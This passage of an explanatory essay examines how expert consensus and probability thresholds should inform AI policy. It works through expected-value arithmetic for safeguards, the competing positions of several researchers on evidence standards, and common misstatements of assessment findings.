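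The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". One of its suggestions is to keep measuring systems after release, through incident reports and usage data, which would shorten the wait for evidence. Governments can also make acting early less risky by giving new rules an expiry date, so that a bad rule doesn't last by default.

### How likely must a harm be?

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a harm that would cost 50. If the harm has probability *p*, the expected loss without the safeguard is 50*p*. The safeguard is worth its cost if 50*p* is greater than 1, so if *p* is above 2%. More generally, a safeguard that costs *C* and prevents a harm of size *H* with probability *e* is worth its cost if

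p > C / (e × H)

A safeguard that works only half the time would therefore need a probability above 4%.

Consensus processes usually require a probability far above 2% before they state that something will happen. A panel using the IPCC's scale can call an outcome "likely" only if its probability is at least 66%. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of harm is above 2%, so it can be worth buying even when the panel calls the harm "very unlikely", a term that covers probabilities up to 10%.

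A panel can also agree on what matters for the decision without agreeing on a probability. Suppose the safeguard is justified if the chance of the harm is above 2%. The panel's 40 members give estimates ranging from 1% to 30%, and 38 of them put the chance above 2%. The panel has no consensus on how likely the harm is and might publish nothing about it, but 95% of its members think the harm is likely enough to justify the safeguard. A government that knows its threshold should ask the panel whether the probability is above it.

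The lack of a consensus that something is dangerous is almost no evidence that it is safe, unless a real danger would have produced a consensus by now. Cotra notes that the chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about 80 years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. For most of that time, the lack of consensus was very weak evidence about whether he was right. Suppose that 95% of real dangers as new as those from AI would still lack a consensus, compared with 99% of false alarms. Someone who initially thought a danger had a 5% chance of being real should then lower that only to 4.8%, which is still well above the threshold.

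People also make the opposite mistake of treating a plausible risk as a consensus finding. Capital FM reported that when the UN panel released its report, Yoshua Bengio said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Like the report's own wording about guarantees, his statement is compatible with almost any probability of such harm. Plausibility alone doesn't justify a safeguard either. If a government spent 1 unit on each of 100 risks, and each risk had a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 50 units, it would spend 100 units to avoid an expected loss of 5.

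Even when the probability is above the threshold, waiting can be the better choice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and a year of research would settle the question. If the danger is real, the harm has a 10% chance of happening during that year. Acting now costs 1, and the harm would cost 50. Waiting has an expected cost of about 0.6 (0.1 × (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1)), because the government buys the safeguard only if it turns out to need it. If the chance of harm during the year is 30%, the expected cost of waiting rises to about 1.6, and acting now is better. The argument for waiting is strong only if research will settle the question soon and the harm is unlikely to come first.

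### The dispute over evidence standards

All of these calculations need a probability, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a usable one for extinction, the most extreme risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that there are no similar past events from which to calculate the probability that AI causes extinction, and no tested theory from which to derive it. The estimates therefore rest on forecasters' judgement, and nobody can check how well forecasters predict rare, unprecedented events. They also argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a guess that reasonable people can reject.

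Unreliable estimates are a serious problem for the 2% rule. If one expert estimates the probability at 0.1% and another at 20%, the rule rejects the safeguard on the first estimate and supports it on the second, and surveys of AI researchers show a spread this wide. But a government that declines the safeguard because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the probability were below 2%, which is no better supported. Narayanan and Kapoor's better answer is to prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Their objection is much weaker for harms such as AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks, because these leave records that people can count.

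Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how dangerous AI is, but she is more sympathetic to their article than most people who share her concern. She compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours even when they are true. Both institutions reach the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, but their rules protect everyone from bias and abuse. She expects that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, vaccine bans would be more likely to follow than careful AI regulation.

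She nevertheless thinks these standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, because the field changes faster than researchers can study it. She hopes the same speed will produce evidence quickly. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and all of that has happened. She thinks researchers have a chance of reaching a consensus strong enough to motivate serious technical standards in time, though she doesn't estimate how large a chance. The failure of the second developer trial is a reason for caution, because it shows that rapid progress can also ruin the experiments needed for a consensus.

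Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This history doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling. But the argument is stronger given that, according to the United Nations panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. If governments need evidence before they can require disclosure, companies can prevent regulation by disclosing little.

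Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell therefore want the first rules to produce evidence. Such rules can pass even a cautious version of the threshold test. If a reporting requirement cost 0.05 units and reduced the probability of the 50-unit harm by a tenth, it would be worth its cost at any initial probability above 1%.

Bommasani would rather speed up consensus than act without it. He proposes that NeurIPS, the AI conference, set up a standing working group, invite papers that try to resolve policy disputes, and hold debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. His best argument is that laws already depend on technical questions that researchers could settle without agreeing about extinction, such as which evaluations are sound and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to its risk. The Biden administration based a reporting rule on computing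 power while researchers still disagreed about whether it was a good guide.

One objection to Bommasani's proposal is that NeurIPS depends on the AI industry for much of its funding, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. He also acknowledges the criticism that consensus processes play down extreme outcomes, and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. His proposal would probably work well for questions about evaluations but badly for the risks that worry Cotra.

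Much of the dispute over standards of evidence goes away if the standard depends on how burdensome a measure is and how easily a government can reverse it. Requiring companies to report incidents needs much less evidence than a treaty to halt AI development. The two sides still disagree about burdensome measures against unprecedented harms, where each can point to a serious mistake that the other's standard would allow.

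### Common misuses

Participation in an assessment can be mistaken for endorsement of it. Bommasani describes the 2025 International AI Safety Report as having "the endorsement of 30 nations", but the 30 countries had nominated members of its advisory panel, as he correctly says elsewhere in the same paper. He helped write the report, so even people who know the process well can easily make this mistake. It would also be a mistake to cite individual contributors this way. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the 2026 edition and Kapoor was one of its writers, but their names should not be cited as support for estimates of extinction risk.

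Summaries of an assessment can present one finding as if it described the whole field. The United Nations panel attributed its doubling time of four to seven months to "one study" of "certain software tasks". The briefing by Tanner and colleagues listed as a highlight of the report that AI agents' "software task capacity is doubling" at that rate. Readers of the briefing can't tell that the figure comes from a single study or that it covers only some tasks. Headlines can also make experts seem more divided than they are. Computer Weekly's headline on the 2024 interim report was about the experts' disagreement, although the article also says that they broadly agreed on the need to understand AI's effects better.

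Old evidence can be presented as current. The briefing also changed "has been doubling" to "is doubling", but by then METR could no longer measure the newest models reliably, so the current rate was unknown. Simpler figures go out of date too. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people were "now" using leading AI systems every week, and five months later the UN panel put the figure at over a billion. Anyone quoting an assessment should give the date its evidence ends, which can be months before its publication date.

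Officials can present their own recommendations as an assessment's findings. The chairs of the UN panel made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. When the report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", and correctly called this "my message", according to UN News (2026). But in the statement that Capital FM quoted, he presented "the cost of waiting is rising" as the report's message. The panel had warned that evidence may come too late, but it had not compared waiting with acting, and which is worse depends on the measure being considered.

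### Stating a consensus claim accurately

An accurate claim of expert agreement includes who agreed, exactly what they agreed to, and the cutoff date of their evidence. It also keeps the finding separate from any decision based on it.

| Common wording | More accurate wording |
|---|---|
| Thirty countries endorsed the report. | Thirty countries nominated members of the panel that advised on the report. |
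| Experts agree that AI may cause a catastrophe. | In July 2026, the 40 members of a UN panel broadly agreed with a report that describes catastrophic outcomes as possible. They did not state how many of them accept that sentence. |
| There is no consensus that this is dangerous, so it is safe. | No panel has found this harm likely. We don't know whether the panels' members think its probability is above 2%. |
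| The science says we must act now. | The panel reports that current safeguards often fail. We think this justifies acting now. |

A minister who wanted to introduce the 1-unit safeguard could say, "Scientists have not agreed that this harm is likely. We put its probability at about 5%, which is high enough to justify the safeguard's cost." Her opponents could then dispute the 5% or the cost, and neither side would need to claim that the experts agree with it.
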